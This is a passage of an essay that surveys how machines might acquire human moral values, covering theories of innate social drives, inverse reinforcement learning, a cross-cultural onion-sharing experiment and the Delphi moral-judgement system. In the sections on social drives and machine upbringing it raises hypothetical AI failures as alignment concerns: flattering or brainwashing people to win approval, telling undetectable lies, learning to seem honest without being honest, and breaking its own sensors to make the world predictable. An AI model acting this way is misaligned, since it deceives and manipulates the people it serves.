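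The budget doesn't show that innate morality must be simple, either. Byrnes guesses that describing the brain's innate rewards would take thousands of lines of code, whereas describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. Ten thousand lines of 50 characters each come to half a megabyte, less than a thousandth of the genome. Even a detailed moral code might fit in the small part of the genome that affects the brain's wiring, and the two legal rules in Mikhail's moral grammar would take up almost no space. Lack of storage is therefore a weak argument against an innate rule about promises. Turner makes a better one, that such a rule would do nothing until something connected it to the child's concept of a promise.

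Genes also needn't store what a child's surroundings reliably supply, as the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued decades ago. Every child encounters objects that fall and collide, so part of what she knows about physics can come from experience instead of her genes. Miller compares this to lungs, which grow properly only in air of roughly the right composition, though it would be odd to say that they learn their structure from the air. Nearly every child also has adults who feed, comfort and scold her. Some of morality may therefore develop about as reliably as lungs do without any gene that specifies it, but a machine has no such surroundings unless somebody provides them.

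### Finding a concept by its examples

A reader of Turner's essay suggested how genes might find a concept that has no fixed location in the brain. They could encode a few compressed pictures of trees. Once the brain had matured, an innate process could test which neuron responded most strongly to all of them and connect that neuron to reward. The same might work for death, with clues such as what follows grave illness, what resembles dreamless sleep and what makes an enemy harmless. Each person's idea of death would fit these clues whether or not their culture believed in ghosts. The proposal would also explain why people become unsure what they value in unfamiliar cases, since a few examples from ancestral life don't fully define a concept's boundaries.

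Turner accepted that this could work in principle but expected most such indirect schemes to fail in practice. Another reply was that adults often have to tell children that death is bad and that the dead person isn't just asleep. People may not need an innate fear of death anyway, because they can see that it would ruin almost every plan they have. Evolution can't have prepared anyone for having an arm turned into a balloon animal, but anyone would hate it because they can work out what they would lose.

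Genes might shape feelings about family more simply, by making the brain store whichever face a baby sees most and connect that face to reward. This would sometimes pick out adoptive parents, which fits the fact that children love them. Turner granted that genes can do such things but denied that this locates the concept of family. The distinction may matter little for morality, because a child who is attached to the right faces will probably care about her family once she learns what a family is.

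A later review of the essay made the broader criticism that many concepts may be tied to feelings from the start. Old parts of the brain controlled fear and hunger long before the cortex evolved, and the cortex learns partly by predicting the signals that these parts produce in the body. Just thinking of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, for example, sets off some of the body's fear response. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this link, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts.

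### Two social drives

Byrnes's theory of moral feeling relies on a mechanism of this kind. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises his picture of the brain as two subsystems. The learning subsystem resembles a neural network that begins with random weights. The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired, and its reward signals determine what the other learns to do.

According to Byrnes, the steering subsystem has innate detectors for people, which respond to things like faces, human speech, ways of walking and soft touch. These detectors switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking about a person." The brain also learns to predict this signal from its other activity. Thinking about a friend resembles being with her, so the prediction can switch the signal on even when she is far away. Genes can attach rewards to the signal because its location in the brain is fixed,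 while learning finds the concepts that trigger it. Something similar would keep people afraid of a spider they can't see, so that closing their eyes wouldn't end the fear.

The result then depends on whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about you. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to believe that a friend or someone you admire feels good, and unpleasant to believe that they feel bad. It teaches people to want their friends to be happy. Byrnes thinks it also makes general principles, such as preventing suffering, seem right when people reflect on them. The reward reverses for enemies, making it pleasant to believe that they are suffering.

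Sympathy Reward can also teach people to ignore suffering. Seeing a friend in pain is unpleasant, and looking away stops the unpleasantness with less effort than helping does. People can also come to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant, as not quite a person or as actually fine. All of these responses reduce the discomfort, so Byrnes expects people to gradually adopt them without noticing.

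Approval Reward comes from the same circuit when the other person is thinking about you. Byrnes writes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that it is strongest when two people are interacting and paying attention to each other. It teaches people to seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they admire. In *Social drives 2* (2025), he gives the example of 13-year-olds, who copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. The norm can be almost anything, from being honest to wearing baggy jeans. People also get a little of this reward by imagining how they look to others. Byrnes suspects some people do this 10,000 times a day, and thinks it is the source of pride.

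This suggests why a promise might matter in itself in Ross's case. The accident victims arouse far more sympathy than a friend who is kept waiting, so Sympathy Reward favours stopping to help. If that were the driver's only social drive, her promise would matter only because breaking it would annoy her friend, much as in Moore's theory. But if she has learned to take pride in being reliable, breaking her word will bother her even when it does her friend no harm.

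One reader doubted that Approval Reward explains why people punish norm-breakers. The reader argued that punishing someone for dishonesty wins approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty, so the practice must have started some other way. Byrnes answered that people get angry with each other for ordinary reasons, such as when one sister wants pizza and the other keeps arguing for sushi, and everyone learns from this that anger shows what a person dislikes. A girl can then get angry at a liar to show someone she admires that she values honesty.

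The theory fits a lot of everyday experience, but the direct evidence for it is thin. Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet identified the neurons that would mark another person as friend or enemy. The drive is also hard to test by looking at behaviour, because it can produce things as different as honesty and baggy jeans. The theory does fit House and colleagues' finding that children in different societies develop a similar readiness to follow local norms, but a more cultural account might fit it too. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Cecilia Heyes disputes the standard view that people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for rules. She proposes an account based on cultural evolution, which defines norms by what people do when they comply, enforce and comment. Byrnes's theory lies somewhere between the standard view and hers, since Approval Reward is innate but isn't specifically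 about rules.

### A machine with one drive, or both

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers giving such drives to a hypothetical AI that learns the way a brain does and becomes far more capable than people. He expects Sympathy Reward alone to produce a machine that ruthlessly maximises pleasure. It might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or replace humanity with something that feels more bliss. People feel a little of this pull too, for example when they are tempted to slip a mood-lifting drug into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually wins in people because it teaches them to respect what others want.

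Approval would be dangerous as a machine's only goal. Byrnes expects an AI that wants people's immediate approval to flatter them, and one that wants their eventual approval to brainwash them. He therefore wants an AI to have both a drive for approval and Sympathy Reward. Some strength of Sympathy Reward between having no effect and overriding everything else should be useful, but nobody knows what that strength is.

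Even with the right balance, the machine might apply its sympathy to the wrong things. It could be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or it could devote resources to the welfare of teddy bears. In humans, the innate detectors reliably cover family members and leave out bacteria, but people disagree about flies, and they change their minds when their friends do or after reading a persuasive blog post. Engineers could build detectors for faces and speech with ordinary methods, but they would have to decide what should trigger them. Byrnes is inclined to tune the detectors only to people and let animals benefit from people's concern for them.

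It is also unclear whether norm-following would survive a large difference in power. Byrnes argues both sides. In the pessimistic case, he notes that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. A machine much cleverer than everyone around it could find lies that nobody would ever detect, and then nothing would stop it from lying. People who have unchecked power or are cut off from social contact often behave badly.

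Byrnes sees some reasons for optimism. He dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but he'll happily annoy people by disagreeing with them if he is sure he's right, so he seems to care more about being honest than about being liked. People can also be moved by how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom they can brainwash. He also thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble while holding great power in Singapore for 30 years.

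Byrnes concludes that such motives can withstand extreme differences in power, but only if they form in the right way. If a machine starts by wanting a particular person's approval, it will probably learn to seem honest, which is easier than being honest. Fine-tuning on human ratings has the same weakness, since raters can reward only what looks honest to them. Byrnes prefers to start with an innate dislike of being confused, which he thinks can grow into pride in finding out the truth and telling others. He explains his own character this way. His introspection and the example of one prime minister are weak evidence about a machine with far more power than any human has had. He expects the plan to fail, but he likes the alternatives even less.

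### Whether a good upbringing would work on a machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks it is a mistake to expect a machine to become kind because kind people raise it. He calls this the detached lever fallacy, after a science-fiction story in which a captain takes the lever that makes an alien ship dematerialise, brings it to his own ship and finds that it works there too. A real lever does nothing without the machinery behind it. Similarly, loving and occasionally strict parenting works on children because their brains evolved to respond to it, and the same upbringing and education would do very little for a lizard.

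Yudkowsky adds that a conditional response needs more machinery than an unconditional one. An animal that grows thick fur only in the cold needs everything that a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way to sense cold and grow fur in response. By analogy, it should be easier to program a machine to be kind than to program it to become kind if its parents are. *Endogenous alignment* similarly argues that adults can teach a one-year-old not to hit by rewarding and punishing her because she has instincts that make her teachable.

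A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay found a weakness in the comparison with fur. A program that multiplies any two numbers is simpler than one that multiplies any two except 6 and 13. In the same way, a general learner may not need a separate mechanism for each thing it absorbs, and an engineer might have to do extra work to stop it from picking up human attitudes. But this doesn't show that the learner would adopt those attitudes as its own.

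Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more specific argument in *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the website for their book. They guess that our ancestors predicted other people by using their own brains as models, a shortcut that worked because all human brains are alike. On this account, our ancestors came to feel some of what they imagined others feeling, which is why people wince when they see someone else's toe hit by a rock. A neural network doesn't start with a humanlike brain, and it has no toes and feels no pain. It has to build its model of people from scratch, so training can't give it empathy through the same shortcut.

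*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* offers a more hopeful view, suggesting that simulating other people may already bring a weak drive to give them what they want. An AI must simulate people well to follow their instructions, so as it became more capable, it might also become more inclined to help. It would need a good enough simulation of people but not a shared anatomy.

Byrnes's theory counts against both stories in their simplest form. On his account, a desire lasts only if it keeps predicting reward. Someone who winced when another person hurt a toe would soon learn that her own toe was fine, and the feeling would fade unless an innate reward such as Sympathy Reward kept it going. The same should happen to a machine that had a slight urge to please the people it simulated. But Byrnes's theory describes brains that never stop learning. If developers train a network and then fix its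 weights, an urge present at the end of training could remain.

Viteri takes the opposite view in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, arguing that a sufficiently capable AI's training data and training procedure matter more than its hardware, learning rule or architecture. For example, someone who wants to predict what a language model will write about ancient Rome would do better to read about ancient Rome than to study the model's weights. Successful networks also tend to form the same concepts, such as detectors for curves, and Viteri expects values to converge too because they are made of concepts. On this view, even octopuses that invented modern AI would have fairly human values, because they would have had to learn to cooperate on a huge scale to make computer chips.

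The step from concepts to values is the weakest part of this argument. Two people can share the concept of a promise but care very different amounts about keeping one. Viteri admits that a civilisation devoted to making paperclips could also coordinate well, and leaves the link between cooperation and human values for later. Viteri also expects AI to become clever before it becomes wise, and imagines it looking back with regret on the people it killed in its youth, so this kind of convergence would come too late to save them.

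In the discussion under the essay, Byrnes asked what would happen if a loving family raised a rock. Viteri objected that a rock isn't an AI, so Byrnes described an AI that wanders around the house until it finds a chessboard and then plays against itself for ten years. It has the same home as a child but learns only chess. A machine trained to predict what it sees and hears wouldn't have a human childhood either. If the mother began "How are", it would continue "you doing, my sweet child?" It would learn when other people say they're hungry. If engineers gave it a hunger signal of its own, it would learn to ignore the signal because it doesn't help predict what others will say.

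Viteri proposed letting the machine act as well, so that it would seek out situations it could predict. Byrnes pointed out that the machine could most easily make the world predictable by breaking its own sensors. Viteri eventually agreed that programmers have to build something in, but thought a little would be enough.

Viteri's case is strongest for moral verdicts. Every sentence about promises in a network's training text changes its weights, so in principle it could learn how people judge promises without feeling anything like sympathy or pride. Moral motivation is harder to get this way, just as Byrnes's machine would predict hunger but never look for food. Training has to reward a machine for keeping promises, or at least lead it to imitate people who do.

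*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motives can be unlike ours, as long as together they make it behave safely whenever it actually has the chance to go rogue. For example, a machine might refuse to deceive people without feeling any shame. Safety is a lower standard than reproducing human values, since a safe machine could still not know when an accident justifies breaking a promise.

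## Inferring values from behaviour, and the assumptions this needs

Nobody has managed to write down a reward function that captures when an accident justifies breaking a promise. But people decide such cases all the time, so a machine might work out what they value by watching them. This approach is called inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and arrives at behaviour. The machine observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

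Economists have long estimated people's preferences from their choices in a similar way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economics and inverse reinforcement learning have arrived at much the same mathematics. Both fields estimate reward functions because these can predict behaviour in situations where there is none to copy. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars heavily for so long that there is no record of how Danes behave when the tax is low. Economists estimated what Danish car owners want and used this to calculate what they would do under other taxes. The largest real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers inferred travellers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills and scenery from 110 million trips, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

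A moral reward function would be attractive for the same reason, because a machine that only copied past decisions about promises would have no decision to follow in a new kind of case.

### From choices to a reward function

The machine starts with a record of a person's choices and the options she had each time. It then applies an assumed rule for how people choose, given what they value, and searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable under that rule.

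The simplest rule is that people always choose what is best by their own lights, but then a single slip would wreck the inference. Researchers therefore usually assume that choice is noisy:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and an action's value includes the rewards it leads to later. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Choices are completely random when β is 0 and approach perfect rationality as β grows (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021, *Human irrationality*).

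Imagine a woman who has had to choose ten times between keeping a trivial promise and stopping to help a stranger, and who helped eight times. She was four times as likely to help as to keep the promise, so:

exp(β × (value of helping − value of promise)) = 4

value of helping − value of promise = ln 4 ÷ β ≈ 1.39 ÷ β

If β is 1, helping is worth 1.39 more to her than the promise. If β is 2, the difference is 0.69, and if β is 0.5, it is 2.77. Her choices determine the product of β and the difference in value, but not either one separately.

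This matters when the machine compares her choices in different circumstances, but not if it only needs her ranking, since helping comes first for every positive β. Suppose she helps 90 percent of the time in the morning and 60 percent in the evening. With β fixed at 1, the machine will infer that the difference in value falls from 2.20 to 0.41, meaning that she cares less about strangers in the evening. But she might care just as much and make more mistakes when she is tired, in which case the difference stays at 2.20 and β falls to about 0.18. A machine making decisions for her in the evening would need to distinguish between these explanations.

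Even a perfectly accurate rule linking values to behaviour leaves more than one reward function that fits what a person does. Adding 5 to the reward for entering a café and subtracting 5 for leaving it makes no plan better or worse (ignoring any discount on later rewards), because everyone who goes in comes out again. The original and adjusted reward functions lead to the same behaviour, though the adjusted one seems to describe somebody who dislikes leaving cafés. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the general result that behaviour identifies a reward function only up to adjustments of this kind.

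An inaccurate rule is a bigger problem. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that very mild errors in the rule can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the noisy-choice rule tolerates many errors that the assumption of perfect choice doesn't. But neither tolerates a mistake about how much people discount the future or what their actions lead to.

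Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people, since nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the answer. When the program treated people's systematic biases as random errors, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. When it had the right model of the bias, it could learn more from biased people than from perfectly rational ones. In one driving example, far-sighted drivers merge in the same way whether or not they like speed. Short-sighted drivers reveal their preference, because those who like speed start to overtake on the right and those who don't stay in their lane.

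### Cake, fruit and a theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine can't also learn people's biases from their behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They also assume that the machine already has complete information about what the person would do in every possible situation.

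The theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. This is because, for any behaviour the machine has observed, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour.

Take a man who always chooses cake over fruit. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Value of cake | Value of fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks what he values most | 1 | 0 |
| Perverse: picks what he values least | 0 | 1 |
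| Habitual: takes cake regardless | 0 | 0 |

Watching him at more meals won't show which of the three pairs is correct, because they all predict that he will choose cake every time. In the noisy-choice formula, the perverse eater has a negative β.

The pairs disagree about what a machine should serve him. Suppose cake and fruit can each be worth anything from −1 to 1. If the machine always serves cake and he is a perverse fruit-lover, he may get −1 when he could have had 1, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst average loss to 1, and no other policy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, that whatever a machine does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

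Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Inserting two minus signs, one in the planner and one in the reward function, turns a rational cake-lover into a perverse cake-hater, and the two programs are almost equally long.

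Some absurd pairs are also about as simple as any pair can be. Every pair has to generate the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The habitual planner needs only that program and an instruction to ignore the reward. Another absurd pair combines a rational planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. If that pair were correct, the person would never make a mistake, and missing a train would mean they had wanted to miss it.

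Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair, the one people would recognise as right, is more complex than these. It would have to describe every bias precisely. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and philosophers have tried for thousands of years to find a simple theory of it.

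These are weak reasons. Human behaviour is complicated too, so the sensible pair could be long and still be the shortest way to generate it. Physicists could likewise replace real laws with a "law" that allows whatever happens, yet few conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. If Byrnes is right that the brain has one system that issues rewards and another that learns from them, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might well contain both. Even then, the machine would have found the person's innate rewards, not what she values after forty years of learning, and the problem of the two minus signs would remain.

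The theorem assumes that the machine already predicts people perfectly. The difficulty starts when it has to help them get what they want or correct their mistakes, because it then needs to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes.

### What people assume about each other

The missing premises, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, are about how behaviour relates to values and can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Examples are that people aren't perverse, or that a choice someone regrets once sober was probably a mistake. The theorem is related to David Hume's point that no description of what is the case entails what ought to be.

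A driver passes an accident to keep an appointment and feels terrible all evening. Most people would say that she cared about the victims but lost her nerve or didn't stop to think. They treat her guilt as evidence of her values and her failure to stop as a mistake. A machine could instead treat her failure to stop as evidence of her values and her guilt as a malfunction. It would then infer that she values punctuality above strangers' lives and help her to be punctual.

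People often agree about each other's motives, although the theorem applies to them as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. If so, these assumptions are a large and easily overlooked part of human moral background, but they needn't be specifically moral. A child who uses her own mind as a model of other people's would have many of them without having to learn them. Adults also tell her things like "he didn't mean it", but to learn from this she must already assume that adults usually mean what they say.

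The agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. The Yasawans who rejected honest mistakes as an excuse for hitting someone may also have had a different idea of what a mistake shows about a person.

People disagree about how many assumptions a machine would need. In the discussion of Armstrong's blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, one reader thought a few obvious ones would do. He had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he thought this was reason enough to reject the perverse planner. Armstrong agreed that any particular wrong answer is easy to rule out. But many others remain, and he expected that anyone who kept adding assumptions until only the right answer was left would in effect have written the reward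 function by hand.

Another participant pointed out that plausible assumptions can be false in important ways. For example, a machine might assume that people are better than chance at getting what they want. If people were unknowingly making some terrible future more likely than random behaviour would, the machine would infer that they want that future.

The disagreement seems to be partly about how accurate the inferred values need to be. Google Maps can recommend better routes with a crude model of how people choose, because a wrong guess about how much someone dislikes hills wastes a few minutes. Armstrong wants values that a very powerful machine could safely maximise, and a small error in those values could be disastrous.

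### Teaching, talking and psychology

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as unaware that she is being observed. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a two-player game in which only the human knows the reward function, but both players receive the human's reward. This gives the robot a reason to learn what the human values and gives her a reason to teach it. The robot also doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own. If it infers that she wants coffee, it aims for her to have coffee, not to drink some itself.

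Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher for a watching robot, because she never shows it where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot overheats. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a woman makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Without the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that expected her to do what was best for her at that moment would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

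In simulations with 500 different reward functions, robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from an expert who only maximised reward. They did best when they assumed the human was moderately reliable. Robots that assumed random behaviour learned nothing, and those that assumed perfection often couldn't distinguish between reward functions that lead to the same best path.

Teaching gives a machine much better evidence, but the theorem still applies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human knows her own reward function and acts sensibly to convey it. Someone who loved fruit but perversely acted against her own preferences would teach the robot to serve cake. The two assumptions are reasonable for somebody making paperclips, but less safe for Ross's case, because he knew of no principle for weighing promises against accidents and so couldn't have told a robot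 his own reward function.

Asking people what they want does not remove the need for assumptions, because speech is also behaviour and the theorem covers all behaviour. A fruit-lover who perversely acts against his own preferences might say that he loves cake. If we assume that people usually mean what they say, speech is very informative, and text is full of people explaining one another's motives. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their values vary with the order of the questions, and that people sometimes change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. A machine that relied on such reports would still need a way to choose between conflicting answers.

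Looking inside the person might also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, he is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she'll probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. She makes the same call under exactly opposite reward functions, but the algorithms in her head differ. An observer who could read those algorithms would know which she wanted, provided the observer also knew which brain activity represented the cards and which represented Bob. Knowing that takes further assumptions.

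More varied observations can separate motives that look alike in a single case. A girl who gives her cake to her brother may dislike cake or like her brother. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) found that a program can tell such motives apart by observing agents in different groups. The program has to assume that each agent weighs its own welfare against that of others.

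The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx would take the assumptions from human psychology. When Ben picks up a tin of anchovies, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. A program that knows Ben hates anchovies can conclude that he made a mistake. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that programs can also infer values from other values. We know that people value their health, so we can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even though hardly anyone has shown this by their behaviour.

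In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome to a person is its value in itself plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. If having flu has a value of −100 to Miriam, and she believes that a vaccination cuts her risk from 10 percent to 4 percent, the vaccination is worth 0.06 × 100 = 6 to her, even if she enjoys nothing about it. A machine could work this out without having seen her get vaccinated. Many human values follow from others in this way, though together they may look like a long and arbitrary list.

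This would help a machine with new cases, but only where the answers follow from the starting values. The weight that Ross gave to promises for their own sake doesn't follow from concern for health or happiness, so it would have to be among the starting values. The approach also assumes that people's desires fit together rationally, which excludes the perverse planner. De Font-Reaulx cites a lot of neuroscience that gives good reason to make this assumption, but it doesn't settle every question about whose errors to correct. For example, De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help someone smoke if he wants to smoke only because he thinks it's harmless.

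Engineers often supply the starting values. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a list of the values that matter in a setting. Their program then learns what each value means in that setting and how much weight each person gives it. They tested it on simulated firefighters and on simulated journeys through a road network based on Shanghai's. This approach fits surveys of societies, which suggest that people everywhere care about similar things but weigh them differently, though it requires somebody to list the right values at the start.

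### Sharing onions

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried inverse reinforcement learning on the behaviour of real people. They propose that an AI could learn a community's values by observing it, as a child does. Their participants were 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Earlier studies had described Latinos as more collectivist, so the researchers expected them to be more altruistic.

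Everyone played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks in adjoining kitchens each make as much onion soup as they can in 60 seconds. A soup takes three onions and earns 10 points. The cook on the left has onions close to the stove, while the cook on the right has to walk much further. The left-hand cook can help by leaving an onion on a counter between the kitchens, but this takes time away from making soup. Participants began on the left and didn't know that the other cook was a computer program. The program called for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed.

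In this first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered and White participants shared 0.14. Participants then played a round on the right, where the program helped half of them. When they returned to the left, those it had helped shared more than in the first round, and the others shared about the same amount.

The researchers used only the first round to recover the reward functions. They cut it into 2,958 episodes, each of which began when a participant picked up an onion and ended when the participant put it in the pot or on the shared counter. Participants gave the onion away in 476 episodes. The researchers used a neural network as the reward function and trained a simulated cook to maximise this reward. They compared how often the cook was in each situation with how often the participants were, adjusted the network to reduce the difference, and repeated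 the process. They did this separately for each group, for the sharing episodes, and for the non-sharing episodes.

The reward for onions in one's own pot was set at 1. On that scale, the reward for the other cook having an onion was 0.27 in the reward function learned from Latino participants and 0.08 in the one learned from White participants. It was 1 for the cook trained only on sharing and 0 for the one trained only on not sharing.

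The researchers then rearranged the onions, counters and cooks to make six new kitchens. Helping took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two and about the same number in one. In all six, without further training, the reward function learned from Latino participants favoured sharing more strongly than the other one did.

A harder test used a different game, in which an AI with 5 units of money and a neighbour with 2 both faced random expenses. At each of 100 steps, the AI could keep its money or donate one unit. It received a reward of 1 for having money, −1 for running out, and either 0.27 or 0.08, depending on its reward function, for the neighbour having some. The AI with the "Latino" reward function donated more often.

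This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers did the difficult part by hand. They decided that "the other cook has an onion" corresponds to "the other agent has money", carried over those numbers, and added the penalty for running out. An AI with a larger reward for its neighbour having money could then be expected to give more away. They also didn't ask people to play the donation game, so nobody knows whether the Latino participants would have been more generous in it. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention that Maasai men play an economic game differently when the experimenter describes it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

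The researchers also chose the reward function's inputs, 18 numbers that covered things like the cook's position and direction, whether there was an onion on the shared counter, and whether the other cook had one. If they had left out the other cook's onions and the shared counter, the AI could hardly have learned to value sharing. None of the 18 numbers recorded the calls for help, so the AI couldn't learn to help people who ask. Since the training data came from the first round, it also couldn't learn to repay a kindness, although the participants did repay kindnesses.

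The method also relies on a version of the noisy-choice rule, under which carelessness could look like generosity. Sharing was the rarer choice, and a less reliable player makes rare choices more often. If one group gives away 1 onion in 10 and another gives away 1 in 6, the second group may care more about the other cook, or it may have the same values and a reliability parameter β about 27 percent lower. There is no sign that this happened here, but a model that assumes equal reliability would attribute the whole difference to altruism.

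It's also unclear how much of the difference was cultural. Men shared more than women, and this gap was about twice as large as the one between the ethnic groups. Men made up 48 percent of the Latino participants but 22 percent of the White participants. The groups still differed after the researchers adjusted for gender, but the AI learned from the unadjusted data, so its "Latino" reward function partly reflects the higher share of men. An earlier version of the study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), reports that gender, age, ethnicity and politics together explained only 8 percent of the variation in altruism. Participants also gave up only points when they shared, since the researchers paid everyone a flat fee.

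The experiment shows that a program can recover a group's average tendency from what its members do, and can apply it in slightly different surroundings without retraining. That is part of what a child does when she picks up her culture's values. But the program was given a list of 18 things that might matter, while a child has to discover for herself that the other cook's onions are relevant and that giving someone money is like giving them an onion.

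Children also learn from what people say. In House and colleagues' experiment, children shared more after hearing an adult call sharing right, and a child can learn a rule from scoldings even if she has never seen anyone follow it. Oliveira's AI learned only how often people share, so it could not represent a community that believes in sharing but rarely shares. It acquired something like a motive to share without judging that sharing is right. If the participants had all kept their onions and felt guilty about it, the AI would have learned to keep them too.

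## How much of human moral judgement a language model learns from text

Oliveira's AI learned what people did with their onions but not what they thought about their choices. A language model has nearly the opposite kind of evidence, since it has no experience of sharing but was trained on more writing about right and wrong than a person could read in a lifetime.

### From predicting words to giving verdicts

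Suppose a model in pretraining meets the words "Spanking a child who misbehaves is". To predict the next word, it has to know what people say about spanking. Training penalises the model by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually follows. If 70 percent of such sentences continue with "wrong" and 30 percent with "justified", a model that gives "wrong" a probability of p, and "justified" the rest, has an average penalty of:

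−0.7 ln(p) − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The average loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.7, matching its share of the verdicts in the text. If the model gave it 0.9, the average loss would be about 0.76. So pretraining teaches a model how common each verdict is, without making it settle on one. It also teaches which writers give which verdicts, because the surrounding words help with the prediction. After "The headmaster wrote in 1890 that", the word "justified" becomes much more likely.

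Fine-tuning then narrows this range of voices with far less data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety, and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The conversations came to about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 550 billion in the earlier stages.

### Delphi

The Allen Institute for AI tried to teach moral verdicts more directly with a system called Delphi. From October 2021, anyone could type a situation into Delphi online and get a judgement. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced the system, and Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave a later account in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

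Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. The researchers assembled it from four existing datasets of judgements by paid online workers, mostly educated white Americans. The underlying language model had 11 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and had already been trained further on common-sense questions. Moral judgements often depend on common-sense knowledge. Someone who doesn't know that putting a coin in an electrical socket can cause a shock can't see why it is wrong to ask a child to do it.

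Delphi agreed with the workers 92.8 percent of the time on situations from the Norm Bank that were not in its training data. GPT-3, an OpenAI model without this training, agreed 60.2 percent of the time, and the later GPT-4 agreed 79.5 percent of the time. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models don't learn enough morality from general training and need explicit moral teaching.

Two other results suggest that the models had already learned most of what they needed from general training. GPT-3's agreement rose to 82.8 percent when its prompt included up to 30 examples from the Norm Bank. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so GPT-3 must already have had most of the knowledge it needed, and the examples mainly clarified the task. Delphi reached 86.9 percent after training on 0.1 percent of the examples, fewer than 2,000, and 93.2 percent after training on the full set. Part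 of that gain may come from learning the habits of these particular workers, such as where they drew the line between acceptable and good.

The kind of example mattered as well as the number. Delphi scored 89.7 percent when trained on a mixture of simple acts, such as "speaking", and acts in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". It scored 87.1 percent when trained on simple acts alone, although that training set was seven times as large.

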